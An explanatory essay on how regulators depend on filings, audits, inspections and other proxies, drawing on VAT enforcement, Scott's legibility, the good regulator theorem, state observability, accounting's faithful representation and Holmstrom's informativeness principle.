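# How regulators rely on filings, audits and other proxies, and whether governing requires accurate representations

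## What regulators can see and what they cannot

A regulator is a public body that holds people or companies to a set of rules, such as a tax authority, environmental agency, banking supervisor or food inspectorate. Regulators seldom see the conduct that their rules cover. Tax officials don't watch each sale, and an inspector may visit a chemical plant on only a few days of the year. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006) points out that regulators are poorly placed to spot dangers on the ground and lack firms' private information. They therefore work from records such as tax returns, invoices, test results and audit reports. Laws on advanced AI also rely on records, chiefly of the computing power used to train a model and the developer's own account of what the model can do.

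The *state* of a thing is its actual condition, such as what a shop sold in March or what a chimney emitted. (It does not mean a government here.) An *observable* is a quantity or record that the regulator can obtain and that depends on the state but is distinct from it, such as the shop's till roll, electricity bill or suppliers' invoices. A *proxy* is an observable that the regulator uses in place of a state it cannot observe directly or cheaply. A *representation* is the description that an institution assembles from its observables and acts on. For the shop, this would be the tax authority's file, with its monthly returns, a trade code and perhaps a risk score.

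### From a sale to a decision

Suppose the shop sells a lamp. The sale has many details, including who bought the lamp, how long they haggled and whether the shopkeeper promised to mend it if it broke. At this first step, the invoice keeps only the date, the goods, the price and the tax. The shopkeeper may also write down a lower price than the buyer paid, or write nothing. Tax authorities try to prevent such misreporting. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) describes how Chile's tax authority approves and stamps numbered receipts in advance, so that a firm has to explain any missing one at audit.

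Next the shop copies the invoice into its ledger. Someone has to decide which month and account the sale belongs to, and can make a mistake in copying. Most Chilean firms kept these books by hand at the time of Pomeranz's study. Once a month the shop adds up the ledger and files a return with its total sales and total input costs. The authority cannot tell from these totals that the shop sold a lamp, or to whom. Only very large firms, and a small number that had chosen to file online, sent anything more detailed, so the authority did not generally know which firms traded with one another.

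The authority then places the shop in an official category, such as "small retailer, household goods". A shop that also repairs lamps and lets out the room upstairs may still get a single code, and officials will compare it with the other shops under that code. Finally, the authority decides which taxpayers to question. The Chilean authority compared each declaration with whatever third-party information it had on file, and every year it sent letters to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers with the largest discrepancies, requiring them to explain or correct the figures. A shop just below the cut-off gets no letter, just like a shop with perfect books.

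### The value-added tax and the missing invoice

Value-added tax (VAT) is the standard example of a tax that generates its own evidence. It spread from 47 countries in 1990 to 166 in 2016, according to J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*, partly because advocates claimed it makes evasion harder. That claim depends on whether buyers have a reason to ask for invoices.

Suppose the tax is 20 per cent and all prices exclude it. A supplier sells a lamp to a shop for 100 and adds 20 in tax. Assuming the supplier bought nothing taxable itself, it passes the whole 20 to the authority. The shop sells the lamp to a customer for 150 and adds 30 in tax. It deducts the 20 it paid to the supplier and sends the authority the remaining 10. The authority receives 30 in total, which is 20 per cent of the final price and the same amount a sales tax at the till would have raised.

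The shop can deduct that 20 only if it holds the supplier's invoice, so it asks for one. Suppose the supplier wants to hide half the sale and offers an invoice for 50. The supplier would save 10 in tax and the shop would lose 10 in deductions, so together they would gain nothing. The shop would prefer an invoice for 200. Pomeranz argues that because the seller gains from understating the sale and the buyer from overstating it, two firms in the middle of the chain cannot profit from colluding, and each firm's purchase records also serve as a record of its suppliers' sales.

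The customer has no such interest. Private buyers deduct nothing, so a receipt is worth nothing to them for tax purposes, and if the shop leaves the sale out of its books, no other set of books contains it. Economists call this the last-mile problem. Tassi and Bussy (2025), in *VAT collection only at the retail stage*, put the most that the shop can evade at the tax rate times its own margin: 20 per cent of 150 minus 100, or 10. The other 20 is safe because the supplier has already paid it. (That holds as long as the shop does not also claim the 20 back. In Chile a claim for a rebate triggers an automatic audit.)

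Some governments try to give customers a reason to ask for receipts. They fine people who leave without one, run lotteries with receipts as tickets, or let people deduct part of the VAT they have paid from their income tax. Evasion by a shop can also spread to its suppliers, because a shop that hides its sales has less need for invoices for its purchases, which makes it easier for suppliers to hide their sales too.

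How much the gap matters depends on the circumstances. For certain products, Germany has moved to a "reverse charge", under which suppliers no longer collect VAT from other businesses and the retailer owes the tax on the whole chain. In the example, this raises the shop's possible gain from hiding the sale from 10 to 30. Yet Tassi and Bussy found no fall in affected retailers' reported sales. They attribute this to strong enforcement and to sales being hard to conceal, because customers pay electronically or want a warranty. This indirect evidence suggests that the larger incentive did not increase evasion, but it does not show how much evasion there was to begin with. Pomeranz considers the usual description of VAT as "self-enforcing" misleading, because a trading partner's records deter evasion only if the tax authority might check them.

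### What goes into a report

The ways in which a report can depart from the facts fit into one line:

r = h(x) + e + d

Here x is the state, meaning everything true of the shop's trade in March. The function h is the measuring rule, which picks out of x the one quantity the authority asks for, such as taxable sales. The term e is unintentional error, d is deliberate distortion by the reporter, and r is the number on the return. If the shop made taxable sales of 10,000, a clerk typed one sale of 150 as 105, and the owner left out 2,000 in cash sales, then h(x) is 10,000, e is −45, d is −2,000 and r is 7,955. The authority sees only the 7,955. A late report also fits the scheme, since it may give h(x) exactly, but for an earlier date.

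One number cannot reveal three unknowns. A second report of the same fact helps, and the algebra shows how. Let the seller and the buyer both report the sale at 100. Subtract the seller's figure from the buyer's, and h(x) cancels:

r(buyer) − r(seller) = [e(buyer) − e(seller)] + [d(buyer) − d(seller)]

The buyer's distortion is zero or positive and the seller's is zero or negative, so the two cannot offset each other in the difference between the reports, and any lie widens the gap. Because the true price cancels out of that difference, the authority can catch a lie without knowing the price. The same cancellation means that cross-checking cannot show whether h is well chosen. If both parties faithfully report a quantity that has little to do with what the regulator cares about, their records will still match. Cross-checking also fails when both sides benefit from the same false number.

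An authority can sometimes estimate how inaccurate its records are overall without knowing which ones are wrong. Chilean officials estimated VAT evasion by comparing the VAT they collected with the central bank's figures for consumption. The estimates of evasion since 1990 ranged from 12 to 27 per cent, but they didn't identify which businesses were evading the tax.

Bamberger argues that the routines that make a firm efficient can filter out the signs of risk a regulator wants to hear about, so that well-meaning employees produce a misleading account that none of them chose. Errors of this kind all lean in the same direction, so e cannot be treated as noise that averages out, and penalties for lying will not remove them.

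### Who writes the record, and who pays for it

Who produces regulators' records, and who pays for them, is a good guide to how much room the records leave for d.

| Record | Who produces it | Who usually pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The regulated party, about itself | The regulated party | A monthly VAT return |
| Third-party report | Someone else with knowledge of the same fact | That other party, as a cost of its own business | A buyer's record of its purchases |
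| Inspection | An official who looks at the premises, product or process | The public, sometimes through fees | An examination of carcasses in a meat plant |
| Audit | Someone other than the author of the report or practice, working to a stated standard | The public for a tax audit; the audited company for most private audits | An examination of a company's accounts |

A private auditor paid by its client, the case in the last row, has a reason to keep the client content, even if it is independent on paper. Bamberger cites the US Senate staff's inquiry into Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The staff examined the board, the auditor Arthur Andersen, the investment banks, the lawyers, the stock analysts, the credit-rating agencies and the securities regulator, and concluded that none had prevented the disaster or warned of it. Payment by the client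 cannot explain all of those failures, because the regulator was on the public payroll. Still, it matters whose money is at risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with outside auditors for chemical plants, including insurers' own engineers, and an insurer that will have to pay for an explosion has good reason to inspect carefully.

### Legibility

Governments also change societies to make them easier to record. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott set out to understand why governments have so often been hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and slash-and-burn farmers. He came to see efforts to settle them as attempts to make a society *legible*, meaning arranged so that an administration can record and count its people and things. Permanent surnames, standard weights, land surveys and population registers all serve this end.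 Before these existed, rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity, and had to depend on local people who had their own reasons to withhold information.

*The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott's lead essay in Cato Unbound, describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name contains what local users most need to know, which is where the road goes. But several neighbouring towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher couldn't tell them apart, so the road's official name is Route 77. The number leaves out the local knowledge, but an outsider can use it to find an injured driver.

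In the book, Scott lists five characteristics of official facts. They cover only what officials have an interest in, are nearly always written, are typically static, are mostly aggregates, and are standardised so that cases can be compared. Officials produce them by agreeing on a unit, classifying each case by it, and adding up the results. Someone whose working life changes from day to day is recorded as either "gainfully employed" or not. Scott also adopts the historian Theodore Porter's observation that administrations tend to prefer a measure everyone can apply in the same way to a more accurate one that they cannot. In the notation above, they will accept a cruder h if every office computes the same h.

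Scott also makes the stronger claim that officials try to remake the world to fit their forms, as when German foresters planted a single species in straight rows. Officials may now have less need to do this. Fourcade and Gordon (2020) argue in *Learning Like a State* that machine learning lets governments derive categories from large amounts of data instead of simplifying society to fit categories fixed beforehand. Detail is still lost, but the losses are harder to trace because no official wrote the categories down or has to defend them.

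### Three kinds of rule

What a regulator needs to see depends on what its rules require. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in.

Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, such as a filter. An inspector needs to check that the filter is in place and running, which is usually cheap. But the filter is a proxy for clean air, and a good one only if the factories are much alike and their technology changes slowly. Performance-based rules prescribe results, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the company choose how to achieve them. The regulator must then measure the result itself, or something closely correlated with it, which it often cannot afford to do.

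Coglianese and Lazer see a case for requiring firms to plan, through what they call management-based rules, where factories differ and results are hard to measure. Their example from food safety shows how such rules change what inspectors observe. US law has long required inspectors to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a practice known as "poke and sniff", but these methods cannot detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards, identify the critical points in the process, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records of all this. Inspectors may still take samples, and they need not approve the plan in advance. But much of what they check is now the plant's own records of how it monitors itself.

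Massachusetts went further with toxic chemicals. Firms there must write a plan for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they need not carry it out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of their planned projects. This is encouraging, though the figure again comes from the facilities themselves. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that if a regulator makes firms carry out every measure their planning identifies, a firm that finds one good for the public but costly for itself has an incentive to hide it or avoid planning.

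Regulators tend to use management-based rules where the conditions they regulate are hardest to observe, and the records these rules produce are the most indirect evidence of those conditions.

### Three questions and four views

Debates about official records often conflate whether a record is true, whether it leads to good decisions, and whether it changes the behaviour of the people it describes. These questions can have different answers.

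A false record can be harmless. If the authority audits every shop with sales above 5,000, the clerk's slip of 45 doesn't change whether the shop is audited. People can also use an accurate record to carry out a terrible decision. Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map drew on an exceptionally thorough population register, and its precision helped the occupiers round up the city's Jews. They eventually deported 65,000 of them.

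The French tax on windows and doors shows how the third question differs from the first. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking around it and counting the openings. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible, so the count remained accurate but became a worse indicator of the size of the house. Scott holds that the resulting damage to rural health lasted for more than a century.

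These questions carry different weight under four views of how records relate to governing. The first is that governing requires an accurate picture, because an authority that is wrong about the state of what it governs will eventually act wrongly on it. A more relaxed view is that a record only has to be good enough to act on, so errors matter only when they would change the decision. Others reply that many official records create the facts they state. In some land registers, for example, the entry itself makes someone the owner, so there is no earlier fact for the record to match. The most pessimistic view is that records become less accurate once people have something to gain or lose by them.

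## The view that governing requires an accurate picture

An agency that mistakes a dangerous chemical plant for a safe one will eventually treat it as safe, so on this view a regulator should want its picture of what it regulates to be as accurate as its resources allow. The best-known formal argument for this comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

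Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that controlling a system requires building a model of it, which engineers had long treated as one option among several. They used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, such as an airport control tower. The system, S, is everything the tower has to deal with, including the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. Snow and mechanical failures disturb the system, and the regulator, R, responds. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome, Z.

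Their measure of success is the entropy of the outcomes, a number for how widely they scatter:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of occasions on which outcome z occurs. Entropy is zero if the same outcome occurs every time, and the best regulator is the one that makes entropy as low as possible.

In one example, a heating controller has an outdoor sensor. Half of all days are mild, a quarter are frosty and a quarter are snowy. With the heating on, the room reaches 21°C on frosty and snowy days and 27°C on mild ones. With it off, the room stays at 21°C on mild days and drops to 15°C on the others. A controller that heats only on frosty and snowy days keeps the room at 21°C all year, so the entropy of the room temperature, H(Z), is 0. If it instead tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to heat, the room is at 27°C a quarter of the time and H(Z) rises to 0.81 bits.

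The proof generalises what went wrong with the coin:

1. Suppose a regulator has the lowest possible entropy, yet in some state it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes.
2. Shift a little probability from the action with the rarer outcome to the action with the commoner one. (If the outcomes are equally common, either direction will do.) The outcomes are now more concentrated, so entropy falls.
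3. But entropy was already as low as it could go. So in any given state, all the actions that the best regulator uses must produce the same outcome.
4. Keep one of those actions for each state and drop the rest. The outcomes stay the same, and the regulator now follows a rule that assigns a single action to each state.

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this rule, a mapping h from S to R. In the example, the rule turns the heat on for frost and snow and off for mild weather. It doesn't distinguish frost from snow, and it contains nothing about the walls, the boiler or the room's temperature. If one action suited every kind of weather, a controller that always took that action would also qualify.

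Later writers have stated the requirement more strongly. The cyberneticist Klaus Krippendorff, whose formulation appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, holds that a regulator needs both enough different responses to control the system and a homomorphic representation of it, meaning one that preserves the system's structure but may treat many of its states as one. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, go further and describe the mapping as one-to-one, which would give every state its own response. The 1970 proof does not require a one-to-one mapping, and Alicea and colleagues themselves accept that a model cannot simply be a copy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a better example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose model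 of a living room is just its own position on a floor plan.

### What the proof leaves out

Conant and Ashby's paper is titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," but its proof covers only the simplest good regulators. A regulator that switches at random between two equally good actions does just as well without a fixed rule tying its action to the system's state. Conant and Ashby answer that such regulators are unnecessarily complex.

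Entropy is also an odd measure of good government, because it rewards constant outcomes even when they are bad. An environmental agency would score perfectly if all its rivers stayed equally polluted year after year. Conant and Ashby considered defining success by a set of good outcomes. They preferred entropy to a numerical measure of error because entropy also works when outcomes can only be classified, like the species of fish in a trawl.

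A more serious problem for public regulators is that Conant and Ashby's proof assumes the regulator can see the state of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that they don't state this assumption, and considers their title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. He repairs the theorem by letting the regulator see only some evidence about the state and requiring it to maximise the expected value of the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator then bases its action on the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the evidence. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from 2025, also lets chance affect the outcome.) So a tax authority that cannot find out whether a shop hides sales could still act optimally if it correctly estimated the probability that the shop does.

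A modest argument for accuracy remains. If two states require different actions, a regulator that confuses them will do worse than one that tells them apart. It is unclear how far the theorem applies to actual institutions, and Li and colleagues think its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result of the same kind, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller can perfectly cancel a given class of disturbances, under suitable conditions, only if it contains a working copy of whatever generates them. To hold a room at exactly 21°C while the temperature outside rises and falls each day, the controller needs an internal process with the same daily rhythm. The copy need only reproduce the pattern of the disturbance, and it is required only for perfect control, which few public agencies attempt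 or come close to attempting.

### Testing the theorems on a thermostat

An ordinary wall thermostat has no outdoor sensor and acts only once the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, because the outcome must always vary somewhat. They contrast it with a cow in icy air, whose skin senses the cold and whose body starts producing heat before its blood cools.

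A thermostat that heats whenever the room is below 22°C follows a rule that maps states to actions. The rule has only two entries, which are to heat below 22°C and to stay off otherwise. The response is the same whether the cause is a cold night or an open window, so if the rule is a model of the room, it is a very simple one.

The second theorem addresses a different question, whether an observer could consistently interpret a device like the thermostat as having beliefs about its surroundings. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many simple robots and simulated creatures perform tasks with no apparent model inside them.

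They begin with a *good set*, the combinations of device and environment that count as success. For their thermostat, these are all the combinations in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The device is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty group of combinations that the pair never leaves once it is in one of them. The observer reads the beliefs off this regulating set, R. When the device is in internal state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

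ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would, so after each action and sensor reading, the new belief has to include every state that the old belief and the evidence leave open. It may include other states too, which amounts to forgetting. Virgo and colleagues prove that a device is a good regulator if and only if these beliefs update consistently, are not all empty, and always imply that the goal is met.

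Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 20°C and off at 24°C. If the room starts at 21°C with the heating on, it will warm to 24°C, cool to 20°C and repeat the cycle indefinitely. The heating is then on only at 20 to 23°C and off only at 21 to 24°C. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 20 to 23°C while the heating is on and at 21 to 24°C while it is off. Both beliefs imply that the thermostat is succeeding. When the sensor reads 22°C, a person would conclude that the room is at 22°C, but the thermostat does not store that number. Another observer could choose a larger regulating set and attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat.

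Virgo and colleagues stress that an observer can interpret the device as holding the true model of its environment, but does not have to. A simpler interpretation may be more useful, and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device. Their theorem lets an observer credit a doorstop, which has only one internal state, with a belief about the door, but that belief never changes and there is little reason to take it seriously. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change as each clue rules out a suspect. Virgo and colleagues do not think their theorem supports Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should start by building a model.

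It also doesn't show that an authority needs an accurate file. A speed bump regulates traffic without any record of the cars. The theorems give more support to the accurate-picture view when an authority, like a detective, has to respond differently to different cases, because its decisions then have to depend on the evidence in some way.

### Working out what the reports leave unsaid

An authority can sometimes calculate a quantity that nobody reports to it. Control theorists call a system *observable* if a series of reports is enough to determine its full state.

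Suppose a factory stores hazardous waste, and the stock grows by the same amount every quarter. If the factory reports 40 tonnes one quarter and 47 the next, the authority can calculate that the stock grows by 7 tonnes a quarter and expect 54 tonnes in the following quarter. If the factory reports only the growth of 7 tonnes each quarter, the authority cannot tell whether the stock is 40 tonnes or 4,000, even after another ten years of reports.

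The general test uses two matrices. Write the state as x = (s, g). The matrix A turns this quarter's state into next quarter's, and C picks out what the factory reports:

x(t+1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t)

Since next quarter's stock is s + g and growth stays at g, the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Stacking C, CA and so on gives a matrix in which each row shows how one report depends on the starting state. According to *Secure State Estimation* (2015), the system is observable if this matrix has full column rank, meaning it has as many independent rows as the state has unknowns, which is two here.

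| What the factory reports | First report (C) | Second report (CA) | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | (1, 0), which gives s | (1, 1), which gives s + g | 2 | Yes |
| Growth | (0, 1), which gives g | (0, 1), which gives g | 1 | No |

With stock reports, the determinant of the two rows is 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, which isn't zero, so the two equations have exactly one solution. With growth reports, every row is the same, so the rank stays at 1 however many reports are filed. If an inspector counted the barrels just once, that would add the row (1, 0) and raise the rank to 2.

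This is the most useful argument for an accurate picture to someone designing a form, because it shows which quantities to ask for. But it assumes that the authority knows A. If growth is not steady, the authority will solve the wrong equations. It also assumes that the reports depend on the state in the fixed way that C describes, which is not the case when a reporter is dishonest.

Suppose the stock is really 40, 47 and 54 tonnes in successive quarters, but the owner reports 20, 22 and 24. The rank is still 2. The authority does its algebra correctly but concludes that the stock started at 20 tonnes and grows by 2 a quarter, when it really started at 40 and grows by 7. The owner can invent any starting stock and growth rate, and the authority can't detect the lie from the figures alone as long as they are consistent with each other.

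Other sources can help if there are enough of them. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021), which deals with attacks on sensors, shows that if up to k sources may be false, the true state can be recovered for certain only if the system would remain observable after the removal of any 2k sources. In the waste example, if one source may lie, three independent stock reports are enough, because the stock can still be determined from the one left after any two are removed. With two reports, the authority may learn that someone lied but not who. Adding a third source that reports only growth would not show who lied. If the owner reports 40 and then 47, the haulier reports 60 and then 67, and a third party confirms growth of 7, either set of stock figures could be right.

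*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) shows that no method can guarantee recovery of a system's true state once half or more of the sources are false. Because liars may coordinate, a regulator's protection depends on how many independent people would have to lie. Four filings from one company give the regulator four chances to catch a careless mistake, but they count as one source if the owner is determined to deceive.

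### What accountants mean by a faithful picture

Accountants have spent a long time on how true a record ought to be, and their official answer is less demanding than one might expect. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) is the work of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its American counterpart is FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Both require financial information to be relevant and to be a *faithful representation* of whatever it claims to represent. A perfectly faithful one would have three properties:

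- It is *complete* if it includes everything a user needs to understand the thing described, including explanations. A figure for a group of buildings should come with a statement of whether it is their original cost or their current value.
- It is *neutral* if nobody has slanted the selection or presentation to make users view it more or less favourably. Neutral information can still influence people, and relevant information is supposed to.
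- It is *free from error* if the description contains no mistakes or omissions and the preparer has chosen and applied the process behind the figure correctly.

Both boards add that perfection is seldom achievable, and that faithful does not mean accurate in every respect. This is because many figures in a company's accounts are estimates of things that nobody can observe, such as the price an asset would fetch if sold. Since no one can check such an estimate against the true value, the boards set requirements that can be checked. The accounts must present the figure as an estimate, explain how the company arrived at it and what its limits are, and rest on a suitable method, properly applied.

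A bank might lend 1,000 to a builder who then struggles to repay. It estimates by a sound method that it will recover 700, reports the figure as an estimate and explains the uncertainty. Even if it recovers only 550 two years later, the 700 was a faithful representation. If the method had given 600 and a manager had raised the figure to 700 to please investors, it would have been unfaithful, even if the builder later repaid exactly 700. Neutrality rules out this deliberate distortion, d in the previous section's notation. Freedom from error rules out clerical slips and badly applied methods, but not the difference between a careful estimate and the eventual outcome.

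FASB also gives an example of a faithful figure that is of little use. A company that receives a building through a government grant could truthfully record its cost as zero, which would reveal very little about what the company owns. An estimate can also be faithful but too uncertain to be of much use, though it may still be the best information available. In such cases the IASB allows a company to report a slightly less relevant figure that it can estimate with less uncertainty. An earlier IASB framework used the term "reliability" and acknowledged that it might have to be traded off against relevance. *Getting a better framework*, a bulletin that the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group and four national standard-setters issued in 2013, records the complaint that this trade-off disappeared when the IASB changed the term to "faithful representation", which was supposed to be only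 a change of wording. The IASB's 2018 framework explicitly allows the trade-off.

Two features of the frameworks limit their use to regulators. The IASB considers its standards vitally important to regulators, but the reports are meant primarily for investors, lenders and other creditors. A company's accounts can therefore meet the standard and still omit what a banking supervisor most wants to know. Both boards also assume that the economic facts exist before the accountant describes them, which the accounting scholar Ruth Hines disputed.

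Still, the frameworks offer a workable version of the accurate-picture view. They call for an honest account of the evidence and its limits, much as Wentworth's version of the theorem requires the right odds.

### Which distinctions matter

The main objection to the accurate-picture view is that its best arguments show a need only for the distinctions that affect action. The heating controller can confuse frost with snow without working any worse. The accounting frameworks let a company leave out a detail that could not reasonably be expected to influence an investor's decision. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the moves in a table, and it would be unhelpful to say that the program had a model of the game. If a crude record reliably leads to the right action, a critic may fairly ask what a regulator would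 gain by improving it.

The reply is that nobody knows in advance which distinctions will matter. Suppose the heating controller's log shows only "heat" or "off", and in spring a crack appears in the roof. The owner wants to know how many days the roof carried snow. The controller once had that information, but nobody kept it because frost and snow called for the same action.

Wentworth gives this reply a mathematical form. In his second theorem, the regulator receives a first round of evidence and has to store the smallest possible summary of it. A second round reveals which task it faces, and it must then act optimally using the summary and the new information. If, for any two different posteriors, the best actions differ in at least one possible task, the summary has to preserve the whole posterior. A regulator that merged "probably frost" with "probably snow" would do worse when the task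 concerned the roof. Li and colleagues make a related point about neural networks. People often want to know whether good performance will carry over to cases outside the test, and a lookup table can't help with that.

This is a good reason to keep more detail than today's decisions need, though how much more depends on how varied future tasks might be. An office that only issues fishing licences can safely discard a great deal. The theorem also applies only to a state that someone has already defined. A log that sorts the weather into frost, snow and mild will not help if wind damaged the roof. And anyone who takes over a detailed record gains every distinction in it, as the Nazi occupiers did with Amsterdam's population register.

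## The view that a record only has to be good enough to act on

Records cost money to make and to check. On the instrumental view, that money is well spent only if someone acts better because of the record. An official may decide a case differently, or a company may take more care because it knows officials will see the record. Accuracy matters only as far as it helps produce one of these effects. A regulator that accepts this view will sometimes deliberately rely on a record that is wrong about many of the firms it covers.

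### A proxy that is usually wrong

Suppose 100 firms store chemicals in tanks and 10 of the firms are dangerous. The regulator doesn't know which 10, but it knows how old each firm's tanks are, and it flags the firms with the oldest tanks. This flags 9 of the 10 dangerous firms and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so two thirds of the 27 flags are wrong.

The regulator can restrict a firm by limiting how much it stores. Restricting a safe firm is needless and counts as a loss of 1. Leaving a dangerous firm unrestricted counts as a loss of 50, which includes the likely harm to its neighbours. Restricting a dangerous firm counts as no loss. The last column of the table shows what happens if leaving a dangerous firm unrestricted counts as a loss of 1,000 instead.

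| Policy | Needless restrictions | Missed dangers | Total cost if a missed danger costs 50 | Total cost if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every firm | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict no firm | 0 | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Restrict the flagged firms | 18 | 1 | 68 | 1,018 |

If each dangerous firm left unrestricted costs 50, following the proxy costs the least, even though most of its flags are wrong. A more accurate record could easily be worse to act on. A file that listed all 100 firms as safe would be right about 90 of them, while the proxy is right about only 81 (9 dangerous and 72 safe). But a regulator that acted on that file would restrict nobody, at a cost of 500.

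If missing a dangerous firm causes a loss of 1,000, one miss outweighs everything the regulator saves by following the proxy, so it should restrict every firm. To find where the answer changes, let L be the loss from one missed firm. The total loss from following the proxy is then 18 + L.

- It beats restricting nobody if 18 + L is less than 10L, so L must be more than 2.
- It beats restricting everybody if 18 + L is less than 90, so L must be less than 72.

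Looking at the two groups of firms separately gives the same limits. The flagged group has 9 dangerous firms and 18 safe ones, so restricting it loses 18 and saves 9L, which is worthwhile if L is above 2. The unflagged group has 1 dangerous firm and 72 safe ones, so restricting it loses 72 and saves L, and the regulator should leave it alone if L is below 72.

Economists define the *value of information* as the cost of the best decision without it minus the cost of the best decision with it. When L is 50, the regulator's best option without the proxy is to restrict every firm, which costs 90. With the proxy, the cost falls to 68, so the proxy is worth 22. If collecting the tank records costs more than that, the regulator shouldn't collect them. Knowing exactly which firms are dangerous would reduce the cost to zero, so it would be worth another 68.

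The proxy is most valuable when L is 9. Both blanket policies then produce a loss of 90, while following the proxy produces a loss of 27, a reduction of 63. When L is above 72, the proxy is worth nothing because the regulator would restrict everyone regardless of the flags. A regulator that is free to ignore the proxy is never worse off for having it. The loss of 1,018 occurs only if a law or a habit makes officials follow the flags anyway.

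All these figures assume that firms have not learned to avoid the flag, for instance by falsifying the dates on their tanks.

### Which records are worth adding

Records also change behaviour, and the standard result on this is the *informativeness principle*. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom 1979) considers an owner who hires someone whose effort the owner cannot see. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. A fixed wage gives him no reason to try hard. Pay that depends on the running time does, but it also exposes him to bad luck, which he dislikes. The best contract is a compromise, and in Holmstrom's numerical case the repairman makes half the effort he would make if the owner could watch him.

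For an owner who doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies

1/U′(s) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a)

x is the running time, s is the pay for that running time, and a is the repairman's effort. U′(s) is how much he values a little more money. The function f gives the likelihood of each running time, and fₐ is how much that likelihood rises or falls if he tries slightly harder. The number λ sets the general level of pay, and μ reflects how costly it is to motivate him. Under the formula, he earns more for running times that extra effort would make more likely and less for those it would make less likely.

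Now add a second record, y, such as a note of which part failed. Holmstrom proves that y can improve the contract for both sides unless the likelihoods split up like this:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

When they do, effort affects only the part that contains x alone, and anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y.

A safety regulator could apply the same test when deciding whether to collect newspaper stories about accidents in addition to keeping its own accident register. Suppose a careful plant has an accident in 10 years out of 100 and a careless one in 20, so an accident is half as likely at the careful plant. If newspapers report 80 per cent of accidents at both kinds of plant, the careful plant will have a reported accident in 8 years out of 100 and the careless one in 16. The ratio is still one half, so the stories add nothing to the register.

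An inspector's note on whether the yard was tidy is weak evidence of care, but it is worth using if it costs nothing. Suppose accidents are half as likely at careful plants as at careless ones, and the yard is tidy on 55 per cent of visits to careful plants and 50 per cent of visits to careless ones, whether or not there has been an accident. An accident with a tidy yard is then 0.55 times as likely at a careful plant as at a careless one, and an accident with an untidy yard is 0.45 times as likely, so the note shifts the odds a little. Holmstrom remarks that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides.

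A record of events outside a person's control can also be useful. In a second version of the repairman example, the machine may break down because of a part he doesn't look after. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if that part failed than if one of his own did. Likewise, farm workers should not be blamed for a poor harvest if a natural disaster destroyed their crop. A regulator that judges plants on their accidents might therefore learn more from a good record of floods and power cuts than from another count of the accidents.

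The record does not have to be detailed either. Holmstrom shows that, under a mild condition, if a signal is worth using, then a version of it with only two values, such as pass and fail, is also worth using.

Several limits of the principle matter for regulation. It assumes that the record is free. When it isn't, Holmstrom suggests checking only after a bad result, or at random, since both give the owner some information for less money. The principle also assumes that the contract can take any form, whereas a regulator may have only a fixed scale of fines. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring someone who is indifferent to risk, because he can bear all the consequences of his own effort. Holmstrom's proof relies on a method that considers small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for cases where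 that method may fail and people may be tempted to make a large change, such as not turning up at all.

The theorem also doesn't show how much a record is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that economists usually cannot solve for the best contract, so it is hard to weigh a more precise signal against its cost. The inspector's note that the yard was tidy passes Holmstrom's test, but it may be worth less than the train fare for the visit.

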